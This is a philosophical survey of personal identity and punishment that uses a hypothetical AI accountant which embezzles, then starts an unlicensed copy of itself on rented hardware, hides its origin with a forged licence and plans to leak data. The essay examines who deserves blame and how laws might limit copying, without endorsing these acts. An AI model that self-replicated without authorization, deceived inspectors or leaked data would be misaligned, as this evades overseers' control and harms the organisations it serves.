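Walker's 2011 paper applies the distinction between type and token identity to people, starting with a choice between two manuscripts. Aliens offer either an undiscovered play in Shakespeare's own hand with the last two pages missing, or a complete copy by one of his lackeys. Since the play matters more than the handwriting, the complete copy is the better choice. Walker then supposes that you are about to have a stroke that will wipe out many of your memories and impair your intelligence. The aliens can make a replica of you without the faulty arteries, but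 only one of the two bodies may live. Most people he has asked would rather the replica survived. Walker concludes that both kinds of identity matter to us. Uploading a person to a computer would preserve the type but lose the token, a loss that might be worth accepting.

In the accountant's case, the original and the copy are therefore two tokens of one person. The copy as a token did not steal the money, because it was not running at the time, but the person it is a token of did. The inspector's secret no longer creates a contradiction, just as a coffee stain on one copy of a novel does not make the novel both stained and clean. Walker rejects Lewis's account and, unlike Lewis, does not need a second thief at the time of the theft, because only one token existed then.

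The theory has several critics, including three in a Russian journal that published a translation of Walker's paper in 2023. In *Punishing (Not)Innocent Persons?*, Nekhaev (2023) objects on metaphysical grounds to treating persons as abstract entities. A type is abstract, like a number or a symphony, and it is hard to see how something abstract could take money or sit in a cell. A commenter in *Personal Identity and Uploading by Mark Walker*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that we are used to abstract entities in logic and mathematics but would be surprised to learn that we are abstract ourselves. Walker could reply that types act through their tokens, as when people say the tiger hunts at night. But then a court can punish the type only by punishing tokens, and it still has to decide which ones and for how long.

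Kochnev (2023), in *Punish no clone*, argues that the distinction runs into difficulties with art objects and with persons over time. Time could cause trouble however the type is defined. If the type is the accountant's exact mental state at the moment of the theft, the original stopped belonging to it a second later. If the type is looser than that, the two runs may still belong to it in ten years, when they have little in common. Suppose the copy then robs a bank. The original knows nothing about the robbery, but it is a token of the same person, and that person robbed a bank. To avoid convicting the original, Walker would have to say that a token is responsible only for what happened on its own line of descent. That is sensible, but it relies on the same kind of history that psychological accounts use.

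Kochnev proposes an alternative based on the ideas of Parfit, who held that desert does not require identity. Nekhaev also separates guilt from identity, but his model is agency law, under which one party answers for what another does on its behalf. A firm may be liable for what its driver did on a delivery, even though the firm and the driver are different parties. The model is an odd fit for the copy, because the copy appointed nobody. Parties can sometimes ratify an act afterwards, but at common law a company generally cannot ratify a contract that someone made for it before it existed.

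Mertsalov (2023), in *In defence of the standard psychological theory*, calls Walker's approach untenable and defends the theory that Walker set out to replace. They disagree about how to handle the escaped prisoner, who avoids punishment only if branching ends a person's existence and only the person who committed a crime can deserve punishment for it. Walker rejects the first assumption, while a follower of Parfit can keep it and reject the second. Walker's moral argument therefore shows that at least one of the assumptions must be rejected, but it gives no reason to prefer types to Parfit's solution.

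### Looking back and looking forward

These theories mostly assume that if the copy was the thief, then the thief was going to be the copy. Sider denies that this always follows. He adapts James Thurber's story about Walter Mitty, a suburban husband who daydreams of adventure. In Sider's version, Mitty gets up every night and really fights crime. At night he remembers his days and his earlier nights, but by day he doesn't remember the nights or know that they happen.

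Sider thinks that Nighttime Mitty was Daytime Mitty, but that Daytime Mitty will not be Nighttime Mitty. He applies a familiar test of identity in each direction. Looking back, a special kind of regret is proper only for what we did ourselves, and Nighttime Mitty can feel it about Daytime Mitty's misdeeds. Looking forward, people have a self-interested reason to care about what will happen to them. Daytime Mitty would love to fight crime, but Sider thinks that if he learned the truth, he would regard Nighttime Mitty as a lucky person who was using his body to live out his dream.

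The two tests give different answers because they depend on different relations. Remembering a life gives a later self a reason to identify with an earlier one, while anticipating and planning a life gives an earlier self a reason to identify with a later one. Neither gives a reason in the other direction. Most people have both kinds of connection with themselves, but Daytime Mitty can neither look forward to the nights nor plan for them.

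Sider treats a person as a momentary stage with past and future counterparts. "I stole the money" is true if the speaker has a past counterpart who stole it, and "I will go to prison" is true if the speaker has a future counterpart who goes there. The counterpart relation doesn't have to run in both directions, although identity in logic is still symmetric. After a division, each later person can truthfully say that they did whatever the earlier person did.

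The accountant's case has some of the same features. The copy remembers the theft from the inside and can regret it or be glad of it. But if the accountant had known beforehand that a technician would start a second run, it might well have thought of the copy as Mitty thought of the crime-fighter, since its own life at the firm would continue. This is one possible application of Sider's idea, not his own verdict on copying. It would be less plausible if the technician had wiped the original, because the accountant would then have had no other future to look forward to.

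If the copy was the thief but the thief was not going to be the copy, the copy could be guilty even though threatening to punish it might not have deterred the thief. To the accountant, "we will punish any copy of you" would sound like a threat against a stranger. The reverse is also possible. A digital mind that planned to erase its memory of a theft might dread tomorrow's punishment as its own, then wake up unable to see the theft as something it had done. Sider suspects that a milder mismatch is common in ordinary lives. Old people tell a life story that includes their adolescence, but adolescents don't yet own the story they will tell when they are old. He says that the questions of how irrational it is to smoke and how responsible we are for our past misdeeds might have quite different answers.

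The philosopher David Velleman argued that division always produces an asymmetry of this sort, because someone about to become two people cannot anticipate either life as hers. Sider doubts this. He imagines a woman who has often entered a chamber that divides people, after which one person wakes up in a red room and the other in a blue room. She remembers waking up in a red room about half the time. He thinks that the next time she goes in, she would expect to wake up in some room and would think it 50 percent likely to be red. This is awkward for his own theory, on which she will certainly wake up in a red room and certainly wake up in a blue one. He concludes that people can be uncertain about their own future even when they know all the facts, though he allows that it is also reasonable to see no uncertainty in the case.

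The force of a threat depends on which attitude an offender takes. Suppose a court announces that it will imprison the copy for twenty years and leave the original alone. An offender who sees the copy as a stranger has nothing to fear for itself. One who thinks like the woman in the chamber sees a 50% chance of serving twenty years. One who accepts the theory without the uncertainty expects both to serve the whole sentence and to go free.

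Digital copying also changes the woman's evidence. Her memories are mixed because both people go back into the chamber, but if the firm always copies the run on the office computer, that run will remember staying in the office after each of a hundred copyings. It will expect to stay there again, so it will pay little attention to threats against copies. The hundred copies all had the same expectation until they found themselves somewhere else.

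The table gives each theory's verdict on the accountant's theft, in the version where the original runs on undisturbed.

| Theory | Did the original steal the money? | Did the copy steal it? | Is the copy a new person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same body or machine | Yes | No | Yes |
| Psychological continuity with no branching | No | No | Yes, and so is the original |
| Closest continuer (Nozick) | Yes | No, while the original survives | Yes, while the original survives |
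| Souls and simple views | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
| Multiple occupancy (Lewis) | Yes | Yes | No, it is as old as the original |
| Branching identity (Cerullo) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types and tokens (Walker) | Yes | Yes as a type, no as a token | No, only a new token |
| Counterparts (Sider) | Yes | Yes | No, though the thief may not have been going to become it |

Parfit's view does not fit the columns, because he would say that the answers in them do not settle what either run deserves. When the offence is the copying itself, a "no" in the last column means that the copying created no new person, so there may have been no offence.

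### What people say about duplicates

Philosophers often defend a no-branching condition by saying that ordinary people would find it absurd for one person to be in two places. Weaver and Turri (2018), in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, tested this in six online experiments with American adults. In the first, 50 people read about Derek, who lives on Earth and wants to visit his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars. A machine scans him, and a figure steps out on each planet and gets a hug. Derek's house on Earth is then empty. Seventy percent of these readers said that Derek hugged both women.

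Some later experiments replaced the machine with a transplant of each half of Derek's brain, and others sent him to fetch clothes or children from two planets. Still others varied how long the two figures stayed away and whether they gained or lost weight.

| Story | People who read a double version | Said Derek did both things | Placed Derek in both locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to wife and mother | 50 | 70% | 56% |
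| Two halves of a brain | 51 | 73% | 51% |
| Fetching clothes or children | 101 | 78% | 81% |
| Staying a second, an hour or a week | 154 | 80% | 77% |
| Gaining or losing five pounds | 100 | 77% | 88% |
| Short version with exact times | 48 | 70% | 79% |

Weaver and Turri conclude that the ordinary concept of a person does not include a rule that a person can be in only one place at a time. The last column is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In the first two experiments, participants had to say where Derek was at the end of the story, and only about half put him in both places. In the other four, they had to say whether he had been in each place at any point. Those four stories also end with a single man back on Earth, holding what the two figures fetched, which encourages readers to think there was one Derek throughout.

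In all the stories with the machine, nobody stays behind on Earth, so they resemble Pummer's crash more than the accountant's case. In *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, De Freitas and Rips (2024) tested a case in which the original stays. They asked 350 people to imagine that scientists had made a perfect copy of them, and then to say who "you" were at the end: the original, the copy, both or neither. When the original was still alive and the story described the copy from the outside, 87 percent chose the original, 13 percent chose both, and nobody chose the copy alone.

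Across the whole experiment, 24 percent of people chose the copy if the scientists had killed the original, compared with 15 percent if they had not. A description of waking up as the copy had a larger effect, raising the figure from 6 percent to 33 percent. In another experiment, 176 people read that the scientists killed the original and later revived it. The share who identified with the copy fell from 32 percent to 16 percent after the revival. Of those who initially identified with the copy, 23 percent switched to the original, 41 percent switched to both, and 34 percent stayed with the copy. The movement towards the original is roughly what Nozick's theory predicts, but the movement to "both" is not.

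De Freitas and Rips suspect that people who answer "both" don't fully mean it. They gave 269 people a story like Weaver and Turri's. Some were asked who Derek was, and 62 percent said both figures were. The rest read that the two figures later came home to Derek's wife, and were asked who could get into bed with her. Of these, 57 percent said both. The difference was statistically significant in their analysis, but it is small, and most people accepted the practical consequence. In a final experiment with 208 people, they asked some to imagine being in two houses at once. Only 26 percent reported imagining two consciousnesses, while the others imagined one that flipped between the scenes or saw them side by side or superimposed. That seems to show more about the limits of imagination than about identity, since a person can believe in two simultaneous points of view without being able to picture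 them.

*One but not the same* (2022) gives another reason for caution by pointing out that "same person" has several uses in ordinary English. People say that someone is not the same person since the war without meaning that they are literally someone else. None of these experiments asked about guilt. The question about Derek's wife comes closest, but it concerns a privilege, and people who would let two men share Derek's marriage might not want to send both of them to prison.

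## The mind that copies itself without permission

The accountant stole $40,000 a week before a technician copied it. Suppose instead that its only offence is starting a second run of itself on the rented computer, in breach of its licence, because it wants a second salary. Philosophers who write about division usually place the crime before the division, and several of their arguments depend on that order.

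### Pummer's blameless division

Pummer restricts his argument to divisions for which "no one is culpable" and in which the resulting people make no errors of their own. Since a drunk driver causes the crash in his example, he presumably means that nobody whose punishment is in question is to blame. He is testing whether deserved punishment can grow without further wrongdoing, and a blameworthy division would spoil the test. The accountant is to blame for its division and for nothing else, so any verdict on it is an extrapolation from Pummer's principles and not his own view.

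One of his conclusions easily extends to the accountant. Lefty can't escape punishment by saying that somebody else was the killer, no matter how the division came about. Similarly, if the copy would have been the accountant had the firm's computer failed as soon as it recorded the snapshot, the copy can't escape punishment by pointing out that the original still exists.

The puzzle about doubled punishment does not arise here. Pummer begins with a killer who already deserves twenty years of punishment and asks how a crash could turn twenty years into forty. The accountant deserves no punishment for copying itself until it has done so. If the penalty is a two-year ban on paid work, the total punishment deserved rises from zero because somebody committed an offence, so a believer in Desert has no contradiction to explain. It remains unclear whether one unlawful command deserves two years in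 total or two years for each resulting mind.

Irrelevance of Others, the principle that someone else's mere existence can't affect what a person deserves, causes more trouble. If the second run had never started, the original would have created nobody. If the original had stopped at the moment the copy started, there would have been only one accountant, which had moved to another computer. So each of the two would deserve nothing if the other did not exist. The principle then implies that neither deserves anything when both exist, and that nobody can ever be guilty of unlawful copying.

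That can't be right, because some wrongs depend on a relation to somebody else. A bigamist's second wedding would be innocent if his first wife did not exist. Pummer could reply that the copy's existence is not "mere" existence, since the accountant brought it about. He could also blame the accountant for giving the command, whether or not it produced a second run. The accountant would then deserve the same for a failed copy as for a successful one, which fits Pummer's view that luck can't change what people deserve. Once both runs exist, the principle applies as usual, so what the copy deserves can't depend on whether the firm has since deleted the original.

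### The same person or somebody new

Suppose the accountant's licence forbids it to create "another person". The copy then has a defence whether or not it is the same person as the accountant. If it is the same person, the accountant created nobody new and committed no offence. If it is a different person, the accountant committed an offence, but the copy did not.

1. The copy is guilty only if it is the person who broke the rule.
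2. Someone broke the rule only if the copying created a new person.
3. If the copy is the person who did the copying, the copying did not create a new person.
4. So if the copy were guilty, nobody would have broken the rule. The copy is therefore not guilty.

The original would rather say that the copy is only more of itself, because then it has broken no rule, while the copy would rather be a different person, because then it didn't do the copying. A court that has to apply the words "another person" must choose a theory of identity before it can convict anyone. On Nozick's theory, the copy is a new person and the court can convict the original. On Lewis's theory, there were two accountants all along, so the copying created nobody and both go free. On a simple no-branching theory, the copying ended the only person who could be held responsible for it and created two new people.

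Sider's theory might allow the copy to be both the culprit and a new person, because the copy could truthfully say "I gave the order" even if the accountant was not going to be the copy. If "another person" means somebody the licensee is not going to be, step 3 is false. Sider does not discuss unlawful copying, and few judges would want a conviction to depend on such a subtle point. It is simpler to reject either the claim that only the person who broke the rule can be guilty or the claim that the rule is about new persons.

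### Counting runs instead of people

Legislators can write a creation rule that does not depend on a theory of personal identity. Strout (1994), in *Should Duplication Be Permitted?*, suggested a law against multiple active copies of the same person, where "same" means sharing any history. People could keep backups for use after an accident, and there might be an exception for duplicates in separate star systems, which would be too far apart to cause serious problems. The accountant and its copy share a history on any theory of identity, so a court applying Strout's definition would not need to choose between theories.

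The proposal *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI agents that already exist. It uses "replicant" for any agent that another agent creates, whether a temporary helper or a copy that persists and does its own work. It notes that agents can now create replicants without registration or a record of the legal authority under which each one acts. An official could require registration and such a record without deciding whether a replicant is a person.

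Such rules settle whether an offence took place, but their wording also affects who committed it. If the law forbids the existence of two active copies, both runs break it while both are running, and each can comply only if one of them stops. The copy would be an offender from its first second, just for existing. Strout's text also offers a better version, which prohibits purposely duplicating yourself, so that only whoever gave the command breaks the rule. Strout does not discuss the difference, but a legislator who wants to avoid punishing a mind for coming into existence should forbid starting a second run.

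Another option is to regulate what copies may claim. In *New in Draft*, an excerpt from a paper on the ethics of unhumanlike AI, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines a wealthy AI person who makes a million duplicates just in time to register for an election. He considers making duplicates wait to vote. Eighteen years seems excessive for minds that are already mature, but even seven years, a typical wait for immigrants seeking citizenship, could cause political chaos after a few election cycles. Limiting each AI to one division a year would still allow the population to grow a thousandfold in a decade. Schwitzgebel thinks we must either risk chaos or treat duplicates worse than they seem to deserve.

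If all runs descended from one licensed mind had to share a single vote, much as Shulman and Bostrom suggested, and a single stipend, the accountant could copy itself freely. The offence would be claiming more than a share. A copy that cast a second vote would break the rule by its own act, so nobody would have to ask whether it had inherited any blame. But an innocent copy would still get only half a vote, and the rule would not help copies that work on terrible terms.

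Schwitzgebel also places duplication at one end of a continuum of ways to create an AI. At the other end, two AI parents blend their initial parameters to make an infant that matures slowly. In between, a creator might start from a ready-made adolescent or add variation to a copy of itself. This makes the dilemma worse for a rule about persons. The more the accountant alters its copy, the clearer it is that the copy is somebody new, and the weaker the case that it shares the accountant's guilt. A rule that counts runs avoids the question of whether the copy is a new person, but still leaves unclear whether it shares the guilt.

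### Does dividing create an extra person?

Some people would object that a creation rule is meant to control the arrival of extra people, so counting runs misses the point. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley (2024) asks whether division brings extra people into existence. On person-affecting views, how much someone's welfare matters depends on whether they already exist, or would exist whatever we did. These views typically imply that we never have to create extra people, however happy they would be.

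Thornley imagines that Anna can either live an undivided life with a welfare of 80 or live a first stretch worth 70 and then have her brain divided. In the second case, the two resulting people, again called Lefty and Righty, each live a stretch worth 100. He considers six possible answers about who would be extra, two of which differ only in whether Lefty or Righty is extra.

| Who is extra? | Thornley's objection |
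|---|---|
| Both Lefty and Righty | Dividing then looks worse for the only person who counts, although it seems better for Anna |
| Only Lefty, or only Righty | They are alike in every relevant way, so there is no good reason to pick one |
| Each is half-extra | Halving their welfare gives the wrong ranking in another case |
| One of them, but it is indeterminate which | Choosing as if each had an even chance also halves their welfare |
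| Neither | Person-affecting views then face the problems they were meant to avoid |

In the other case, Anna's life before the division is worth only 10. Lefty and Righty then get either 90 and 10, or 60 and 60. Thornley argues that the unequal division is better for Anna than an undivided life worth 80, because 10 followed by 90 would be better than 80 if Lefty were the only successor, and adding Righty can't make it worse. The equal division has a higher total and is fairer, so it is better still. But if Lefty's and Righty's welfare counts for half, the equal division is worth 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, less than 80.

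If neither is extra, the welfare of both counts in full. Dividing one person with a wonderful life worth 100 into 1,001 people whose lives are each worth 0.1 would then be an improvement, because their lives would be worth 100.1 in total. Thornley calls this kind of result Repugnant Fission. He thinks it is about as bad as the original problem, in which a theory requires us to give up wonderful lives to create a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

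Thornley doesn't discuss creation rules, but his argument can be applied to them. His objection to counting only one person as extra assumes that Lefty and Righty are alike. The accountant's original stays where it was, which gives some reason to count only the copy. That reason disappears if the accountant loads its snapshot onto two new computers and wipes the old one. Repugnant Fission also shows that a legislator can't declare copying harmless on the ground that it creates nobody extra, since a crowd of copies with barely tolerable lives would be just as large and just as badly off whatever we called them.

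A reader of Thornley's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested counting only the best-off person who results from a division, at least when nobody's life is bad, or giving each further person a smaller weight. If the best-off person counts fully, the next for a fraction r, the next for r², and so on, the weights never add up to more than 1/(1 − r). The reader meant this as a way to add up welfare, but it could also limit stipends. If r were one half, the accountant and all its copies together could never draw more than two stipends.

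Thornley also sketches a more general argument that moral obligations can't depend on questions of personal identity, because those questions are empty and we can stipulate their answers but not discover them. He has some sympathy with this argument but doesn't rely on it. If it is right, it helps lawmakers, who can declare that a second run counts as a second mind just as they declare that adulthood begins at eighteen. But they can't make the copy blameworthy by declaring it so, so its blame would need another basis.

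### Blame without identity

The dilemma disappears if a new person can share the blame for what an earlier person did. In *Fission theories of Original Guilt*, Effingham (2022) uses the name Successor Responsibility for a version of this idea, on which each person who results from a division is responsible for what the earlier person did. He writes that if he murdered someone and then split like an amoeba, both resulting Nikk Effinghams should be punished. He calls the principle relatively popular, but much of the support he lists doesn't help here. For example, Lewis's theory supports the principle by treating each resulting person as identical to someone who was there at the time, so on that theory the accountant created nobody.

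Effingham needs the principle to defend the theological claim that everyone is born guilty of a sin Adam committed thousands of years ago. The obvious objection is that we can be guilty of another person's act only if we could have prevented it. A son can't be guilty of a crime his father committed before the son was born. Effingham accepts this condition and looks for a way in which we could have stopped Adam from eating the forbidden fruit. He suggests that God may have divided Adam into billions of people after the sin and erased their memories of it, so that everyone alive today was there.

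On this theory, the baby born without a permit would be guilty, because it would once have been in a position to refuse. Anyone who says that the accountant's copy is a new person, who did not exist when the decision was made, must either hold it blameless or drop the condition that a person is to blame only for what they could have prevented. Pummer's idea of a continuer gives some reason to drop the condition. The copy could not have prevented the decision, but it is the continuer of somebody who could have, and it lacks that power only because the original mind has another continuer.

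Sebo (2015), in *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, argues that we can be responsible for past acts even if we are not the same agent over time. He models this on how we can be responsible for what other people do. We can be complicit in an act, open to criticism for it, or liable for it. Sebo's argument concerns ordinary lives, but it suggests that the answer for the copy depends on the kind of responsibility. A court could hold the copy liable for the cost of its upkeep without condemning it, and an inspector could criticize it for still thinking that the second salary was worth it. Complicity is harder to show, because it depends on what the copy's predecessor had done by the time of the snapshot.

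### Ten minutes

Suppose the accountant decides at 8:50 to copy itself. At 9:00 it records a snapshot, and for the next ten minutes it checks that the rented computer is ready. At 9:10 it gives the command to load the snapshot, and at 9:11 the copy starts. In another version, the accountant records no snapshot at 9:00. At 9:10 it gives a single command that records its state, sends the file to the rented computer and runs it there. The command takes the snapshot a second later, and the copy again starts at 9:11.

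| | Snapshot at 9:00, before the command | Snapshot at 9:10, during the command |
|---|---|---|
| What the copy intended | To start a second run | To start a second run |
| What its predecessor had done by then | Decided, rented the computer and recorded its state | All of that, and given the command |
| What the copy remembers | Deciding and preparing, but not giving the command | Deciding, preparing and giving the command |
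| What only the original did | Went ahead and gave the command | Let the command finish |

The 9:00 copy remembers intending to give a command and then finds itself on the rented computer. It can work out that somebody gave the command, but it doesn't remember giving it. Effingham discusses a more dramatic gap. On one version of the Adam theory, Queen Elizabeth I goes straight from the Garden of Eden to her mother's womb, skipping thousands of years of history without missing any of her own life. Effingham rejects that version because nobody could survive so sudden a change of body, but the copy skips only eleven minutes and wakes with its mind unchanged.

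The original is responsible for what happened between 9:00 and 9:10. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, an AI person whose friends restore her from a March backup after she commits a crime in July. She might argue that if they had started the backup in March, she would not have been responsible for what her other branch did in July, and that starting it later makes no difference. The 9:00 copy can make the same argument about the command. If it had started at 9:00 and sat idle on the rented computer, it would not have given the command at 9:10.

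Unlike Shriya at the time of her backup, the copy already had the plan. If the accountant had lost its nerve at 9:05 and a technician had loaded the snapshot by mistake, the copy would have had the same memories and the same history up to 9:00. If Pummer is right that luck doesn't affect desert, the copy deserves the same in both cases, which is whatever somebody deserves for planning and preparing to copy a mind unlawfully. Even on Lewis's theory it is guilty of no more than that, because it shared everything with the original until 9:00 and nothing afterwards.

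The copy made while the command was running has a weaker claim to innocence. If someone lit a fuse and divided into two people before the bomb went off, both would remember lighting it, and it would be strange to call either one a mere planner. Likewise, every decision needed for the offence came before the snapshot, and the computers did the rest. If continuers can inherit blame at all, this copy inherits blame for the command itself. The original might be slightly more to blame, because it had almost a minute to cancel.

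Neither copy can remember the start of its run, because the snapshot must exist before anyone can start a run from it. That doesn't excuse the copy made during the command, just as not seeing the result doesn't excuse a gunman who faints after pulling the trigger. These verdicts combine the arguments of Pummer, Effingham and Schwitzgebel in a way that none of them has proposed. They also imply that a careful offender could control how much guilt a copy inherits by choosing when to take the snapshot.

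### Divide and Rob

In Pummer's case Divide and Rob, a man plans a bank robbery and then divides into Lefty and Righty. He intends that Lefty will rob the bank and that Righty will write a cheque to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, and both do so. Pummer thinks that anyone who blames Righty for the robbery has mistaken evidence for guilt, because the robbery only shows that the man had a bad intention before he divided. Any blame that Righty inherits is for that intention, not for the robbery itself. Righty may also deserve punishment for his own conduct if he knew that Lefty was going to rob the bank and neither tried to stop him nor warned anyone.

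The 9:00 copy is related to the command roughly as Righty is related to the robbery. The copy's predecessor formed the intention, and somebody else acted on it. The copy also had no chance to warn anybody, because it wasn't running.

Suppose the accountant planned for the copy to join a rival firm and pass on the shipping firm's customer list while the original went on doing the invoices, and the copy carried out the plan. By Pummer's reasoning, the original deserves blame for the plan and for keeping quiet about it, but no more than if the copy had backed out. Criminal courts would generally disagree, because the punishment for sending someone to steal is more severe if the theft takes place.

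Another reason to hold the original responsible for the leak is that the accountant started the copy partly so that it would leak the list. Pummer's example excludes this reason, because his man did not cause the division in order to produce a robber. A court could convict the original as an accomplice without any theory of identity, just as it would if the accountant had recruited a stranger.

If the copy embezzles money from the rival firm a year later for its own reasons, the original didn't plan the theft and may not know about it. Pummer's view that Lefty's later wrongs don't count against Righty seems right here. At most, the original might have to compensate the rival firm for unlawfully starting the mind that stole from it.

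### Approving, hiding and copying again

The copy also does things of its own as soon as it starts. It might approve of the offence, conceal it or repeat it. Even someone who thinks that the copy starts out innocent can blame it for these, because it did them itself, whether or not it is the same person as the offender.

Approval is the least clear ground for blame. Pummer allows that there might be more fault if Lefty and Righty both still approved of the murder. The accountant's copy wakes up pleased with the plan, but in its first second it has only the attitude the snapshot contained and has had no time to think. It would be fairer to blame the copy for its approval once it has had a chance to reconsider. Even then, approving of an offence is not the same as committing it. A neighbour who thinks the accountant was clever to get a second salary has a bad attitude towards creation rules,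 but nobody would ban him from paid work for it.

A copy can be blamed for hiding, because hiding is something it does. If an inspector asks the copy where it came from and it shows her a forged licence, it has deceived her, and being newly made is no defence. It might still have an excuse if the penalty for unlawful copying is to shut down the copy. Telling the truth could then end its life, and most people would judge a lie told to survive less harshly than one told to keep a salary. Pummer's point that Righty might be at fault for failing to warn the police is also weaker here, because Righty could report a robbery without incriminating himself much, whereas the copy would have to report its own existence. A legislator who wants copies to come forward should therefore make it safe for them to do so.

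If the copy copies itself again, it is itself the offender, and the new copy raises the same problem. The wording of the rule matters here too, because a copy that is a new person could say it never accepted the condition in the accountant's licence. A general rule against starting unlicensed runs would bind both the accountant and the copy.

### What repudiation changes

If the copy thinks the matter over in its first hour, decides that the accountant was wrong and calls the inspector, it avoids the new faults. An official who believes the copy then has less reason to keep it away from spare hardware. She might well not believe it, though, since a copy that approved of the offence would have good reason to pretend it disapproved.

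Whether a copy that repents still shares the blame for the copying depends on the theory of desert. On Pummer's version of Desert, repentance doesn't reduce the punishment someone deserves. If the killer in his example still deserves twenty years after a week in a soup kitchen, the copy can't clear itself in an hour. Some philosophers care more about whether a person identifies with an act, which Pummer describes as embracing the act as one's own, as something that would intelligibly result from one's central beliefs, desires, intentions and personality traits. If responsibility depended on that, a copy whose values had really changed might deserve less blame, but so might any criminal who changed, so copying wouldn't be a special case.

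The copy can also repudiate the offence in two ways. It can accept the blame by saying, "I did that, and I'm ashamed of it," or it can say, "The accountant did that before I existed." On most theories, the original can't honestly say the second. If the copy is a new person, the second statement is true, but on Pummer's view it is no better a defence than Lefty's complaint that somebody else killed the old woman. A copy that said this while still drawing the second salary would be especially hard to believe.

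Repudiation should help the 9:00 copy more than the one made during the command. Some legal systems excuse a person who freely gives up a planned crime before committing it. The 9:00 copy never gave the command, and if it abandons the plan as soon as it wakes, it has only planned the offence. But the original has already carried out the plan, so the copy can no longer prevent the offence. It resembles a burglar who withdraws from a conspiracy without knowing that his partner has already broken into the house. A court might reduce his sentence for the change of heart, though he did not prevent the break-in.

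## The copy restored from before the offence

An offender that chooses when to take the snapshot can go back much further than ten minutes. If the accountant starts its second run from a backup made months earlier, the copy will have the offender's character but know nothing of the plan. Shriya, the AI person in Schwitzgebel's *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, is in this position, although her crime has nothing to do with copying.

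### Shriya's crime in July

Shriya has a robot body and pays for an expensive backup every year. After the July crime she dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya, Shriya-2, is restored from the March backup. Shriya-2 feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke up in August. Alaleh, the AI person she lives with, tells her what she missed. Shriya-2 can't remember the crime, and she will have to retake her knitting course.

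The defence that the 9:00 copy borrowed from her has four steps when set out in full.

1. If someone had installed the March backup in a second body straight away, Shriya-2 would not have been responsible for the July crime.
2. The only difference between that case and the actual one is a delay before installation.
3. A delay before installation can't make anyone responsible for a crime.
4. So Shriya-2 is not responsible.

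Schwitzgebel leaves the third step unstated and does not say whether the argument succeeds. The first step is hard to deny, because by July there would have been two Shriyas with separate lives, and nobody would imprison one for a robbery the other committed.

The second step is easier to dispute, because the two cases also differ in how many Shriyas exist in August. If someone had installed the backup in March, there would be two, and the police could arrest the guilty one. In the actual case there is only one. A follower of Nozick could say that she is now the closest continuer and is therefore Shriya, who has lost five months of memory, as an amnesiac might. Courts do not usually acquit people just because they have forgotten what they did.

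But an amnesiac lived through the crime in July, which may have hardened or frightened her in ways that can outlast the memory. Nothing that happened in July affected the March file. The appeal to Nozick also has the same drawback as in the case where the firm deleted the original accountant, because it makes Shriya-2's guilt depend on somebody else's death.

Schwitzgebel also asks whether Shriya-2 should keep a promise that the first Shriya made in July to lecture in China. Perhaps she should if the backup is five months old, maybe not if it is five years old, and presumably not if it is a backup of a child. Even if she should keep the promise, that wouldn't show that she is to blame for a crime committed in July. People can take on obligations without having done anything wrong, as heirs do when they settle an estate's debts. Shriya-2 might owe the lecture because the audience is relying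 on it and she is the person best placed to give it.

A reader of *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* argued that Shriya-2 has to be punished because offenders could exploit a rule that cleared her. If the first Shriya didn't mind becoming Shriya-2, she could commit crimes and then convert. This is a serious problem for the law, but it doesn't show that Shriya-2 did anything. If the first Shriya had planned the trick before March, the backup would contain the plan, and Shriya-2 would share the blame for the plan. If she thought of it later, a court could still take the proceeds of the crime from Shriya-2 without calling her a criminal.

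### A copy that never decided

Suppose the shipping firm backed up the accountant in March, before the accountant had thought of earning a second salary. In July the accountant decides to break its licence. The March file is available, so it loads that onto the rented computer instead of recording a new snapshot. The copy wakes up thinking it is March. It has the accountant's ambition and low opinion of licences, but it has never decided to copy itself.

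Shriya-2's argument needs a small change here. Someone could have installed her in March without affecting the crime in July, but the accountant's crime was installing the copy. If the copy had started in March, the July offence would not have happened.

Suppose instead that a technician with a permit started the March file on a third computer, and that this run has kept a charity's books ever since. When the accountant breaks its licence in July, the charity's bookkeeper plainly has no part in it. The unlawful copy comes from the same file and has done less since. It is more closely connected to the offence only because the offence produced it, which was also true of the baby born without a permit.

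### Being the kind of mind that would

The case is harder if the snapshot was taken just before the decision. In the earlier version of the case, the accountant made up its mind at 8:50. Suppose it instead loads a snapshot from 8:49, when it was still weighing the salary against the licence. The copy wakes up on the rented computer at 9:11, finishes its reasoning, and concludes that a second run would be well worth the risk, before noticing that it is the second run.

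One reader of *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* remarked that in some versions of justice it matters that "you are the person who would have done that", and added that the law already punishes people for crimes they have not completed, such as attempted murder and conspiracy. But attempted murder and conspiracy both involve doing something. The 8:49 copy has done nothing except reach a conclusion at 9:12, and by then there was no offence left for it to plan.

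Pummer's view of luck seems to support blaming the restored copy. If a would-be murderer deserves no less punishment because his gun jammed, perhaps a copy deserves no less because its snapshot was taken a minute too early. But luck affected only the outcome of the man's decision to kill, whereas the copy's predecessor had not yet decided to commit the offence when the snapshot was taken.

Snapshots would let an inspector find out what a mind would have done, which nobody can do with a human. *New in Draft* discusses Robin Hanson's idea that people might make hard choices by running a thousand duplicates of themselves, giving them time to think, and doing whatever nine hundred of them recommend. An inspector could similarly run the March file a thousand times through a simulated July. Suppose nine hundred runs break the licence and a hundred comply with it. All thousand began with the same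 disposition, so if that disposition were enough for blame, the hundred that complied would be as blameworthy as the nine hundred that did not.

That can't be right. The experiment would give the inspector a good reason to keep the March copy away from spare hardware, and she might think less of its character. It would not give her an offence to blame it for. (It would also create a thousand minds, which is presumably against the rules.)

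### Memory and ownership

Memory is better treated as evidence that a deed belongs to someone than as what makes it theirs. If identity does not tie a deed to a later mind, memory is the obvious alternative, and it would clear both Shriya-2 and the March copy. But Barbara's false memory of a murder did not make her a murderer, and if blame required memory, a digital thief could escape it by deleting its memories of the theft.

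David Shoemaker traces the link between identity and responsibility to Locke's remarks about owning actions. In *Responsibility Without Identity* (2012), he argues that responsibility requires an action to be one's own, and that owning an action is different from being the individual who performed it. The principle that people answer only for their own actions may therefore require only ownership, not identity.

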